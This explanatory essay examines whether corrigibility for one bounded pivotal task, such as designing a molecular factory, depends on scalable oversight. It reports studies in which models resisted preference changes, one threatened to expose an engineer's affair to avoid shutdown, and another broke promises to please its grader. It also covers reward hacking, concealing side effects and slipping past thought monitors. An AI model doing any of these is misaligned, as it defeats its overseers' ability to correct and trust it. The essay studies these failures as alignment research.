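# Corrigibility for a single powerful task and its dependence on scalable oversight

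## What is a bounded pivotal task, and what would corrigibility for it require?

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let its operators correct, redirect or shut it down without resisting or deceiving them. The term comes from *Corrigibility*, a 2015 workshop paper by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues. Most of its authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people.

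Some plans for the first very capable AI require little of it beyond corrigibility. The AI would do one large engineering job, accept correction while doing it, and then stop. The job would be a *bounded task*, with a stated end, limited scope and limited side effects. It would also be a *pivotal act*, an act large enough to prevent anyone else from later building an AI that causes a catastrophe. Researchers disagree about whether such a plan could work without some way for people to judge work they could not do themselves.

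A corrigible AI does not interfere when its operators modify it, slow it down or halt it. It does not hide its reasoning, and it does not manipulate or deceive its operators, especially about anything that might lead them to change it. If it rewrites itself or builds other machines, the new versions and machines stay correctable too. An AI that pursues a goal will not behave this way by default, because for almost any goal, it will achieve less if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal.

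### Correction on one job, and correction in general

Many tasks that seem bounded put no limit on the effort an AI system would spend on them. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave an example in a 2017 talk at Google that MIRI published. In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom runs a program that looks for the action with the highest expected score, and that a full cauldron earns a fixed score, with nothing extra for more water. The broom is never quite certain that the cauldron is full. If it puts the chance at 99.9% and has pails to spare, pouring one more raises the chance slightly, since there might be a leak. So it keeps pouring, and it has a reason to stop Mickey from switching it off.

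A bounded task therefore needs a limit on effort as well as on the goal. Arbital's reference entry *Task-directed AGI* defines a task-based AI as one that follows human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. The entry contrasts this with a "Sovereign", an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, later tried to write down what a task-based AI would need. *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* introduced the exercise as a list of principles for a "Bounded Thing" that would carry out a single task "and not destroy the world by doing it". His list appeared in a work of fiction, and a reader reposted it as *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. Dath ilan is the invented world where the story's engineers live. Under these principles, the AI looks for an adequate solution and stops searching when it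 has one. It prefers solutions with few side effects beyond those that nearly any way of doing the job would have. The operators do whatever vital parts of the thinking they can. Every machine and plan the AI produces has its own off-switch, so that stopping the AI does not leave its creations running. The AI learns only what the job requires and does not model other minds in detail.

The last principle on the list is much more ambitious: the AI should understand the general idea of corrigibility well enough to add safeguards its makers forgot to request. Yudkowsky's fictional engineers would leave this principle out of anything they had to build in a hurry, because it is far harder to define than the rest.

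Corrigibility for one task requires the AI to accept correction and halting, stay within the task's scope and stop at the end. General corrigibility also requires it to respond well to correction in every situation it might ever meet. Advocates of the general version include Max Harms, a MIRI researcher who proposes training an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025, almost nobody had tested the idea in experiments.

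### Why aim for less

The case for the narrower aim starts from how hard the wider one looks. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky distinguishes two approaches to making a powerful AI safe (item 24). The first is to build a Sovereign that wants what humanity would want if we knew more and had thought longer, an idea he calls coherent extrapolated volition. Nobody would need to be able to stop such an AI, because it would already share our values. The second is to build an AI that doesn't want exactly what we want but lets us correct it anyway.

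Yudkowsky thinks the shared-values approach is unworkable on a first attempt because human values are too complicated and nobody knows what data or training method would teach them correctly. He considers the corrigible approach less hopeless, but still unworkable with present methods. He warns that people who don't distinguish the two can talk themselves into optimism by answering objections to one with advantages of the other.

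Arbital gives some reasons why a task-based AI might be easier to make safe. The AI can ask its users questions before and during the task. Its builders can limit its abilities to what the task needs. And describing a safe way to do one thing, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, may be simpler than describing everything that people value. Still, the entry suggests that the change might only take the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It adds that whoever controls an AI that follows orders faces a continuing temptation to misuse it.

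Completing a single task would mainly give researchers time. Rob Bensinger of MIRI argues in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* that if loading human values into an AI is out of reach at first, and many groups will soon be able to build dangerous systems, then the urgent job is to find a way to slow or halt the development of such systems. Researchers could then take as long as they needed over the harder problem of values.

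Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has worked on training AI from human judgments, doubted early on that restricting an AI to human orders gains much. In an exchange with Yudkowsky in the comments on Arbital's entry, he compared an AI that asks people for each instruction with one that predicts what they would have said. The first needs human involvement in every medium- or long-term decision. If people must consult other AIs to make those decisions, and those AIs need human decisions in turn, the human effort required can grow exponentially. Christiano thought this was a large burden for a small gain in safety. Yudkowsky replied that the Sovereign was, more likely than not, much harder to build. Neither persuaded the other, and I don't think the exchange settles the question, since both were comparing systems that nobody had built.

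### The formula that MIRI did not find

A corrigible AI must accept correction even if it has only one task, and Yudkowsky thinks that accepting correction conflicts with goal-directed reasoning. Item 23 of *AGI Ruin* calls corrigibility "anti-natural" and cites as evidence MIRI's failed attempt to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without also trying to get itself shut down.

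MIRI's later account of that work, reposted as *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), describes the attempts. They concern an AI with two scoring rules, U1 for doing its normal work and U2 for shutting down cleanly, and a button that should switch it from U1 to U2. If programmers simply write code that swaps the rules when someone presses the button, an AI still running on U1 has a reason to guard the button or delete the code, because shutdown scores badly under U1.

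A natural repair is to give the AI one combined rule, V, which equals U1 if nobody presses the button and U2 if somebody does. Now the AI has no reason to delete the code, but it does have a reason to influence the press. Say that it expects a score of 0.9 from working and 0.5 from shutting down, and let *p* be the probability of a press. Its expected score is

V = 0.9(1 − *p*) + 0.5*p* = 0.9 − 0.4*p*

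so anything that makes a press less likely raises the score. If the numbers were the other way round, the AI would gain by frightening someone into pressing.

The next idea is to adjust the two rules so that the AI expects the same score either way. If the programmers adjust them only once, the balance lasts until something changes. After a setback at work, for example, the AI expects a higher score from shutdown and has a reason to seek it. Soares described the problem with keeping the two sides equal at all times in a talk at Google. On MIRI's account, a good suspend button should meet three conditions: operators should be able to switch the AI over, the AI should have no incentive to control the button, and it should have an incentive to keep the button working. Permanent equality meets the second condition but not the third, because the AI behaves as if the chance of a press were zero.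 It will therefore accept an update that removes the button as dead code, or build helpers that ignore it.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano writes that MIRI's failure is "not much evidence" that corrigibility is unworkable. He argues that society had spent very little effort on the problem, and that MIRI would also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He also draws an analogy with animal breeding, saying he would expect people carefully bred for friendliness and corrigibility to be friendly and corrigible across the range of present human behavior, and perhaps well beyond it. MIRI concedes part of the point about effort in its 2025 account, which says that the world has worked on this far less than on string theory.

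Later work supports Christiano on the narrow question of whether a formula exists. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proves corrigibility in the off-switch game, a simple mathematical model in which an AI chooses whether to leave a person able to switch it off. Nayebi's agent ranks five separate scores in strict order of priority, and its reward for a bounded task is only one of them. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, converts nearly any goal into a corrigible version without loss of performance. Under this method, the AI predicts its reward assuming it could prevent updates to its goal without sacrificing anything, so it gains nothing by actually preventing them.

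Yudkowsky's second argument, which these results do not address, is about training. He compares training a capable AI to be corrigible with taking a system that has learned arithmetic and teaching it that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The lesson may hold on problems like those in training but fail on unfamiliar ones, because it conflicts with everything else the system has learned. Even with a formula to aim for, developers would still have to train a system to follow it and ensure that it keeps doing so.

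Evidence from existing systems can be read either way. MIRI's account cites a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, resisted changes to its preferences, as MIRI had long predicted capable AI would. A reader commenting on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* replied that such experiments have other explanations, and that the language-model agents of the time mostly had other kinds of problems. This is a fair comment about those agents, but a weaker objection to a prediction about much more capable systems.

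### How large the act has to be

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately narrow to keep people from stretching the term to cover anything useful. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis would not count, because the next group could still build a dangerous AI the day after. One of the entry's candidates is an AI that copies human researchers into computers and runs them at high speed, which would give them decades or centuries of working time to make AI safe before anyone else caught up.

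The most quoted example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train and run AI. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky offers it as a mild overestimate of the power that a pivotal act would need, and says he chose it partly because he could honestly deny advocating it. The job would be needlessly hard to do safely, because tiny machines would have to hunt down every GPU on Earth in an enormously complicated open environment. The example is useful for testing whether a proposal for making AI safe would still work on an AI capable of something that large.

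His standard for success is low by comparison. He would accept a powerful AI that completed a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Christiano thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided, and the two also disagree about whether any act could be large enough to matter and still weak enough to be safe.

### Judging work that one could not do

*Scalable oversight* means methods that let supervisors judge, and so train or steer, systems more capable than themselves. The *supervisor* is the person, group or weaker AI that must approve, reject or halt the work, and the *designer* is the more capable AI that produces it.

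*Decomposition* splits a question into smaller questions whose answers together settle the original question. *Amplification* makes a supervisor more capable by giving it AI assistants that answer sub-questions. Developers then train a new AI on the result and repeat. In a *debate*, two AIs argue over a claim and a weaker judge decides who is right.

Suppose a group of operators wants a molecular factory, a very small machine that assembles materials with atomic precision, to use for one pivotal act. Yudkowsky often reasons about such machines in *AGI Ruin* because people have already analyzed in some detail what physics would allow. Critics doubt that even a very capable AI could design one without long laboratory work. The factory here could be any machine whose design is beyond the operators.

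The designer delivers its answer as several megabytes of instructions for fabrication equipment. A megabyte of plain text is about as long as two novels, and these instructions are harder to read. If the designer is corrigible for this task, it would have stopped halfway had the operators asked, it has put nothing into the design beyond the factory and its one job, it has included an off-switch, and it does no more work after delivery. The operators have the files, whatever explanation the designer gave them, and the results of any tests they can think of. They now have to decide whether to build a design they could not have written themselves.

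## Why would corrigibility on one task depend on someone judging the work?

The operators who ordered the molecular factory need someone's judgment at three stages. During the designer's training, someone has to tell corrigible behavior from behavior that only looks corrigible. While the designer works, someone has to notice if it should stop. Once it delivers the design, someone has to accept or refuse it. A proposal can remove the need for judgment at one stage without removing it at the others.

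### Labels, stopping and acceptance

Developers train current AI systems partly by reinforcement learning. A *grader*, which may be a person or a program, scores what the AI does, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. This can teach corrigibility only if the grader can recognize it. A grader can easily tell whether an AI halted when told to, but it is much harder to tell whether the AI reported every side effect it knew about, or whether it wrote an explanation to inform the operators or to steer them.

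Suppose the graders penalize side effects but notice only the ones they understand. An AI that reports every side effect loses points for those the graders would have missed, so it scores lower than an AI that reports only what they would have found anyway. Training then favors concealment, although nobody intended it. In his MIRI essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky makes the general point that human raters make systematic errors, so whatever best predicts their ratings will also predict their errors (item 20). He adds that an AI can also earn a high rating by deceiving or replacing the rater (item 18).

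An off-switch raises a different problem, because operators have to know when to press it. Suppose that halfway through the job, the designer chooses an assembly method that would also let the factory copy itself. A perfectly corrigible designer would halt if asked, but the operators see only more instructions they cannot read, so they don't ask. Some stops, such as a time limit or a cap on computing power, need no judgment, but they limit how much work the AI does without warning anyone that the work has gone wrong.

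Someone also has to judge the finished design, because a corrigible designer can still get the chemistry wrong or misunderstand the request. In a written discussion in late 2021, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo suggested an AI that only states plans and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky replied that this is no significant improvement if the plans are powerful enough to save the world in human hands. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, was more hopeful. He argued that such a plan could cause extinction only if it were so complicated that the people carrying it out didn't realize where it led. He thought there was a real chance that precautions of this kind would be enough up to the level of AI that a pivotal act needs. Much of their disagreement is about whether people can check a plan they could not have made.

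Operators could skip the check if they had good reason to trust the AI designer. But that trust would depend on how they trained and tested the AI, so a mistake in the training labels could still affect the decision to build.

### An AI that thinks only about nanotechnology

In 2022 Yudkowsky described the design he considered least likely to end in disaster, although he still expected it to fail. Developers would make one AI as corrigible as they could and have it think only about nanotechnology and their single intended use of it. The AI would start with no learned knowledge of AI design, its programmers or minds in general. An alarm monitoring its internal workings would go off if it began to reason about any of these. He thought this safer than having several AIs watch one another for deception, because those AIs would have to think about minds and deception all the time.

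When the alarm sounds, the operators shut down the whole line of research rather than block one train of thought and continue. Suppose the alarm catches each dangerous thought with 95% probability, independently. If the operators block each one and continue, the chance that the alarm catches all of the first twenty is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so at least one probably gets through. If they stop for good at the first alarm, the only dangerous thoughts that can get through are those that come before it. Item 27 of the MIRI essay adds that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

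The design would make the decision to stop much easier, because operators would ask whether the AI is thinking about people, and they could answer that without understanding the chemistry. An AI that knows nothing about its operators would also have trouble planning to fool them, so what it designs might contain mistakes but would be less likely to contain traps.

Researchers can already build rough versions of Yudkowsky's alarm. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a monitor that Anthropic ran on the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled, the monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the task never mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it. This is close to what the alarm would have to do, though nobody knows how many cases the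 monitor missed.

Alarms that read only what a model writes down look less promising. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported a similar change between two of its models. An alarm would therefore have to monitor the model's internal activity directly.

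Keeping the AI ignorant of minds may be harder than building the alarm. The most capable current systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about people, so developers would have to give up most of that text or find a way to remove what the systems learn from it about minds. A reader asked Yudkowsky how anyone could know that the technology for a pivotal act can be designed without thinking about minds. Another objected that published nanoscale experiments come from different laboratories with different equipment and fit many accounts of how matter behaves at that scale. That reader argued that even a superintelligence would need long laboratory work to find out which account is true. If so, the plan would take longer, but the operators would get test results along the way that they could judge for themselves.

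At the end, they would still have to accept or refuse the factory, and Yudkowsky himself thinks no human could check such a design.

### Objectives in strict order

Nayebi's agent ranks five scores in this order: waiting for permission, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes, and doing the task. The simplest version of the off-switch game has one round. The AI sees part of the situation and sends the person a message. Then it acts, switches itself off, or waits for the person to say yes or no.

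The AI maximizes a weighted sum of the scores, with weights α₁ to α₅. The first score is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching off, so waiting gains 2α₁. In the worst case, waiting could cost 2α₃ in truthfulness, α₄ in reversibility and 2Bα₅ on the task, where B is the largest size the task score can have. Waiting is therefore always better if

2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅

and the designers choose weights that make this true. Further conditions keep truthfulness and reversibility above the task. Nayebi's first theorem proves that every optimal policy then waits, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages and pursues the task within those limits. The proof holds even if the person is poorly informed or makes mistakes.

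So the AI will defer to a person with bad judgment, but the person may not benefit. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, because an AI can be corrigible and do harm on average, or help on average and violate corrigibility. To guarantee that the person benefits, he adds an assumption called *vigilance*, which is that the person says no whenever acting has a lower expected value than shutting down, given what the person can see and what the AI has said. The factory's operators lack the ability this assumption requires.

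A second assumption concerns learning, because developers cannot write down a perfect score for truthfulness and the AI has to learn one from data. Nayebi gives an upper limit on the chance of failure when the learned scores are slightly wrong. In a single round, this limit rises in proportion to the error, which is reassuring.

The result for many rounds is much weaker. It uses a discount factor γ, the weight the AI gives to the next round's score compared with the present one. In the July 2025 version, every safety margin has to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest total score possible in a round. The smallest margin is at most α₄, and the largest total score is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights are all larger than α₄. The requirement can therefore be met only if γ is below 1/9, which means the AI would have to care very little about later rounds.

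The bound on failure also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term for each round. With γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, the factor is about 1.1 billion. The theorem then gives a guarantee only if the errors are less than about a billionth of the safety margins. An engineering project would take far more than ten rounds.

A bounded task does make it easier to check whether an AI will violate corrigibility. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every AI and every environment, whether the AI will ever do so. Such a program would solve the halting problem, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary computer program ever stops. But an efficient check exists for a fixed number of steps, and a bounded task has a fixed end. The check requires a complete description of the environment, which for a molecular factory means the part of the physical world where it will operate.

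Nayebi concludes that the remaining difficulty is the ordinary problem of learning the scores accurately. He notes that existing measures of truthfulness work on conversations of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), and extending them to AIs that work for hours will need richer data. For the factory, that data would have to show which claims about an unreadable design are true, so the framework still depends on good labels.

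### Training on tasks that people can check

Perhaps nobody has to label the hard cases. Developers could train the AI to be corrigible on tasks that people can judge, and rely on it to behave the same way when it designs the factory.

*AGI Ruin* gives two reasons why corrigible behavior would have to generalize far beyond training. Developers cannot train a dangerous AI by letting it act and seeing whether it kills or deceives its operators, so they have to train it in conditions where failure is harmless (item 10). A million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would also be too expensive (item 11). An AI that can do the job must therefore have abilities that generalize far beyond its training, and its corrigibility has to generalize as far as those abilities do.

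Yudkowsky expects abilities to carry over further than good aims do (item 21 of the MIRI essay). When an AI's false beliefs lead to wrong predictions, training corrects the beliefs. Nothing similar corrects an aim that fits the training cases but differs from the intended aim everywhere else.

In the 2021 discussion, Shah instead predicted that AI systems would start with shallow rules of thumb that gradually become deeper, with no sharp change to a new kind of planning. He also thought there was a real chance that their planning would end up aimed at something good enough without much deliberate effort. If he is right, developers could move from safe tasks to the dangerous one in small steps and check for problems at each.

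*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how far alignment training carries over in older Claude models. The tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where misbehaving would serve its goals. In one dilemma, the model learns that it is about to be decommissioned and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer called off the shutdown, which is a plain failure of corrigibility.

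Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas with well-behaved answers reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them lowered it to about 1%. But training on test-like dilemmas did not improve results on separate, broader audits, so developers who relied on it would have made the problem harder to see without doing much to solve it.

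In another set of examples, a user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well on the tests as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and better on a broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the misbehavior rate rose to 19%. In another experiment, documents about the constitution combined with stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit of such documents also persisted through further reinforcement learning.

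These results are encouraging because a model that had only given advice behaved better when it had to act. But people could judge both the advice and the actions, and the model was about equally capable in each. The operators need corrigibility to carry over from work they can judge to work they can't, and to a more capable AI. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to *reward hack* (score well by exploiting a grader's mistakes) in training that encourages it. Lindsey is more cautious about the overall record, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

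### Would a nearly corrigible AI help to finish the job?

Christiano has argued that the training need not be perfect. A corrigible AI may have only a rough idea of what its overseer wants, but it knows that the overseer would like that idea to become more accurate. It will help to correct itself, and it will try to make any AIs it builds share the overseer's preferences. He calls the range of imperfect designs that improve in this way a *basin of attraction*. Max Harms makes a similar claim for AIs whose only goal is corrigibility. If the basin is wide, developers need good judgment only at the start, to get the AI inside it.

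Wei Dai, an independent researcher, doubted that an AI could learn enough corrigibility to get that far. His 2018 post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* examined Christiano's plan to train an AI from a human overseer by amplification. The overseer would see only small pieces of each task, partly because a large piece might contain something that manipulates or corrupts them. Dai compared this with translation, where translators use much of their knowledge only when they read a whole sentence, and could not explain that knowledge. Knowing how to help someone while leaving them in control may be similar. If so, an overseer who sees only fragments would teach the AI to be overly literal. Showing the overseer larger pieces would convey more of this knowledge but bring back the risk of corruption.

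In his example, he asks an AI to make money, and it secretly hacks into his bank without knowing that he would object. Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence, and that a capable AI could probably avoid it. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it expected to be corrected. He thought this behavior would be much easier to prevent, since the AI has to deliberately avoid correction.

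This distinction answers part of Dai's objection, because an AI can misread its user badly and still accept correction. But the reply assumes that somebody finds out about the hack and recognizes it as a mistake. Christiano also said that work remained to determine whether and in what sense avoiding incorrigible behavior creates a basin.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* makes a more general criticism. It accepts that developers could repeatedly test a nearly corrigible AI and fix the flaws they find, but argues that they soon run out of visible flaws, while the ones that matter appear only in conditions they have not tested. It compares this to building a new type of cargo ship with only a lake to test it on. The builder can quickly find leaks and drag. But to know whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, the builder needs a theory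 of waves and corrosion, and tests of each part against the stresses it predicts. AI developers have no comparable theory, and when they train away a bad behavior, they cannot tell whether they have removed its cause.

The AI's cooperation is of limited help. It can report flaws it has noticed in itself, but, like the developers, it can only guess what it will want after much more learning and reflection. The author lists ways an AI could pass every test and still go wrong later, and concludes from them that this path is nearly certain to fail. But the author concedes that the estimate is very rough, and that a deliberate search for flaws can turn up far-fetched ones.

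The criticism is weaker for a bounded task. The conditions that worry the author most arise after an AI has run a series of large research projects, redesigned itself and thought hard about its own situation. Developers of a single-task AI would try to prevent all of that, but they would still have to move the AI from tests where a mistake does no harm to a job where it might.

### Does the AI accept correction, or does it please its grader?

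If the designer were corrigible, it could help a great deal with oversight by explaining its design honestly, pointing out the parts it was least sure of and suggesting how to test them. But an AI that only wanted to look corrigible would offer explanations too, so the operators can rely on this help only if they already know that the designer is corrigible, and they may need oversight to find that out.

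Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, studied a version of this problem in existing models. An AI that wants what its developers intend and an AI that wants to please its grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They generated fictional memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.

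Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it complete its coding task. The model was a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. It broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in the same training, the rates were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

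The method worked fairly well. Højmark and colleagues first tried it on three models they had trained to please a user, a grader or a company's leadership. It identified the right party in nearly every case, though it often failed for the model trained to please users. They then applied it to harmless choices of coding style at four stages of o3's training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its choices in conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little. The trend was weak or uncertain on some tests. The results come from unfinished versions of an older model, so they are no guide to how often today's released models break promises.

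They do show that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce honesty that depends on what the model thinks its grader wants. Corrigibility could depend on the same thing. An AI with this kind of corrigibility would accept every correction in testing, then deliver a factory design that looked right to people who couldn't tell whether it was. Training against the bad behavior that developers find may not help, since it might only teach the AI what they reward in that situation.

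The same study suggests a partial solution to this circularity. Nobody had to judge difficult work to get these results, because anyone can see whether a model broke a promise. Operators could apply such a test to the designer without understanding the factory. The test would fail if the designer recognized the planted documents as false, but Højmark and colleagues found no clear signs that their models doubted the documents.

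Ordinary tests also provide some information. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes its tests as proxies and warns that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. In one study, models that frequently reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might fear the opposite. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use.

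AI systems have also begun to help with alignment research. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked without human direction on 10 categories of failure, such as deception and privacy violations. For each, it found a training change that improved scores on public tests without making the model less capable. Anthropic did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

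People can therefore learn something about whether an AI is corrigible before they trust it, and an AI they only partly trust can help them learn more. If each new AI is only a little more capable than the last, they could make some progress this way. But all of this evidence comes from behavior that people or simple programs can score. It can support trust in the designer on a job that nobody can score, but only by inference from easier cases.

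### What would remain if one proposal worked

If the nanotechnology-only design worked as Yudkowsky hoped, the operators would have a clear signal for when to stop, at least for the danger that the AI starts reasoning about them. They would still need good labels to make the AI as corrigible as possible, and would need to check the factory for honest mistakes.

If developers could build Nayebi's agent exactly, it would wait for permission and never lie. Its approval step would send every decision to people who might not know whether to approve. They could ask it questions and trust that its answers were honest, which would help a lot, but a truthful AI can still be wrong about how the factory will behave. Developers would also need accurate labels to build the agent.

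Successful transfer would remove more of the burden, because developers would need to label only tasks that people can judge. An AI that stayed corrigible on the factory task would warn its operators when it saw a reason to stop. A wide basin of attraction would have a similar effect, since the AI would help correct whatever the first round of training got wrong. In either case, someone would have to confirm that the AI was still corrigible on the harder work.

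Under all of these proposals, the operators still have to decide whether to build the factory. They have to look for mistakes even if the AI is honest, and if they are unsure of its honesty, they also have to look for flaws it may have hidden on purpose.

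## Can people check a plan they could not have made?

The operators now have the factory's design and must decide whether to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks nobody in their position could check it well enough. Paul Christiano points out that people routinely judge work they could not have produced. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks judging work in most fields takes nearly as much expertise as doing it. The three disagree partly because they use "checking" for several activities.

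### Yudkowsky's argument

Items 28, 29, 30 and 36 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's essay for MIRI, can be read as one argument:

1. If people can't already carry out a pivotal act, an AI that plans one must use something about the world that they don't know. At the least, it knows that a certain series of actions leads to the result they want (item 30).
2. The AI considers options that people would not, so they can't go through all the possibilities or foresee every consequence in their heads (item 28).
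3. The plan has its effects in the real world, which is vast and which people only partly understand (item 29).
4. A correct design does not reveal why it works to someone who doesn't know the laws of nature it relies on (item 36).
5. People therefore cannot use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do.
6. If they could, the AI would be much weaker than people in that field, and its plan would be too weak to be pivotal.

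Yudkowsky concludes that if an AI's plan could save the world, people could not make it safe by checking it first. His example for step 4 is that someone in the thirteenth century could study an accurate design for an air conditioner and still not understand why the air comes out cold. He applies this above all to human minds, which people also understand poorly. An operator might watch an AI's whole strategy for persuading him and not see why it worked.

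Step 1 gives only limited support to step 5, because people can often confirm a fact they could not have discovered. For example, someone who can't find the two prime factors of a huge number can still check them by multiplying them together. Step 5 therefore depends heavily on step 4, where the missing knowledge is too deep for the supervisor to pick up from the design. But the person in the thirteenth century has only the design. A corrigible designer would also explain the physics and suggest small experiments, such as letting compressed air expand and feeling it cool. Christiano thinks AI systems may well gain most of their scientific knowledge through reasoning and inquiry that human scientists would recognize, which would make such explanations easier to follow.

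Step 6 sets a very high standard, since nobody knows *all* the effects of a new bridge before it opens. Engineers approve a bridge when they have ruled out a short list of unacceptable effects, and the operators might be able to do the same. Yudkowsky supports this step by arguing that you couldn't fully vouch for the plans of someone as clever as you who was trying to fool you. His argument is a good reason to worry about deception, but it doesn't show that people can't check honest work.

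His argument is more persuasive when applied to a particular machine. In the 2021 discussion with Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, he described a factory whose tiny manipulators follow megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, and said no human could check what all the instructions were for. He suspected that optimists avoid this problem by staying vague about what their AI does. They imagine it supplying complete recipes for such a factory when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint about a proof when asked how safe it is.

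### Christiano's examples

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls Yudkowsky's claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He says it doesn't fit practical experience in research and development, where checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

When a reader asked for examples, Christiano gave several:

- A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognize an important new idea without being able to produce one.
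- Checking software is easier than writing it, if the programmer provides clear explanations and good tests and the reviewer can try the program out.
- Confirming that general relativity explains known phenomena is much easier than inventing it.
- Anyone who can run experiments on a quantum computer can tell whether it works, which is much easier than building one.

He thought the same was almost certainly true of judging a design and manufacturing process, though he had less firsthand experience of that. He also included philosophy and ideas for aligning AI, especially when the author has to supply a convincing justification.

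Jason Wei, an AI researcher, gives similar examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

In most of these cases, the person checking can use a finished product or compare a theory with existing data. The manufacturing process is the case most like the factory, and it is the one Christiano knew least about. He also had a different kind of pivotal act in mind, since his example is an AI's contribution to alignment research. Scientists can argue about a research paper for months before anyone relies on it, and they can try its methods on weak systems first.

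But people may not be good at judging alignment research either. In a later exchange, Yudkowsky imagined a foundation that wants an AI to tell it honestly whether its forecasts about advanced AI are groundless. The foundation holds essay contests to learn what it is getting wrong, and its judges always give the prize to someone who says the danger is even smaller than the foundation thinks. If the foundation trains an AI on those judgments, the AI will learn to be reassuring. Yudkowsky said MIRI would have the same problem, because training rewards an AI for finding the flaws in whoever judges it.

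Christiano's optimism about AI doesn't depend on this dispute. He writes that the point about checking is not part of his central plans for aligning AI, and that his research focuses on cases where almost everything goes wrong.

### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth's main objection is that in many fields, most of the difficulty is in knowing what questions to ask and what to pay attention to. Knowing this takes expertise, so someone who couldn't do the work will often miss what matters when judging it.

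In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Christiano to this point. He says that if he researched his keyboard, water bottle, desk or refrigerator in depth, he would usually find a fault that made his life worse and that would have been worth paying to fix. Companies don't fix these faults because buyers don't notice them. A badly placed screen, for instance, may hurt someone's neck for a long time before they work out why.

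Several readers thought Wentworth's argument missed the point, because a person can tell that a water bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one. Shah replied that Wentworth was arguing against the claim that checking is *easy*, while Christiano had said only that it is *easier* than making. Undetected faults in a refrigerator would count against Christiano only if building a better refrigerator from scratch were easier than noticing them.

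Suppose human engineers would need ten million hours to produce a design, and checking it takes 1% of that. Checking would still take 100,000 hours, which is about 50 years of full-time work for one person, though a team of 100 could finish in six months. If human engineers could never have produced the design, the operators can't use a ratio like this to judge whether people can check it.

In another of Wentworth's examples, he pays a contractor to write part of an app and gets back a large block of code. He has to know whether the code does what he wants and whether it has security holes. Software tools can prove such things, but only from a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. Wentworth says writing one is at least as much work as writing the code, even when he understands what he wants well enough to state it.

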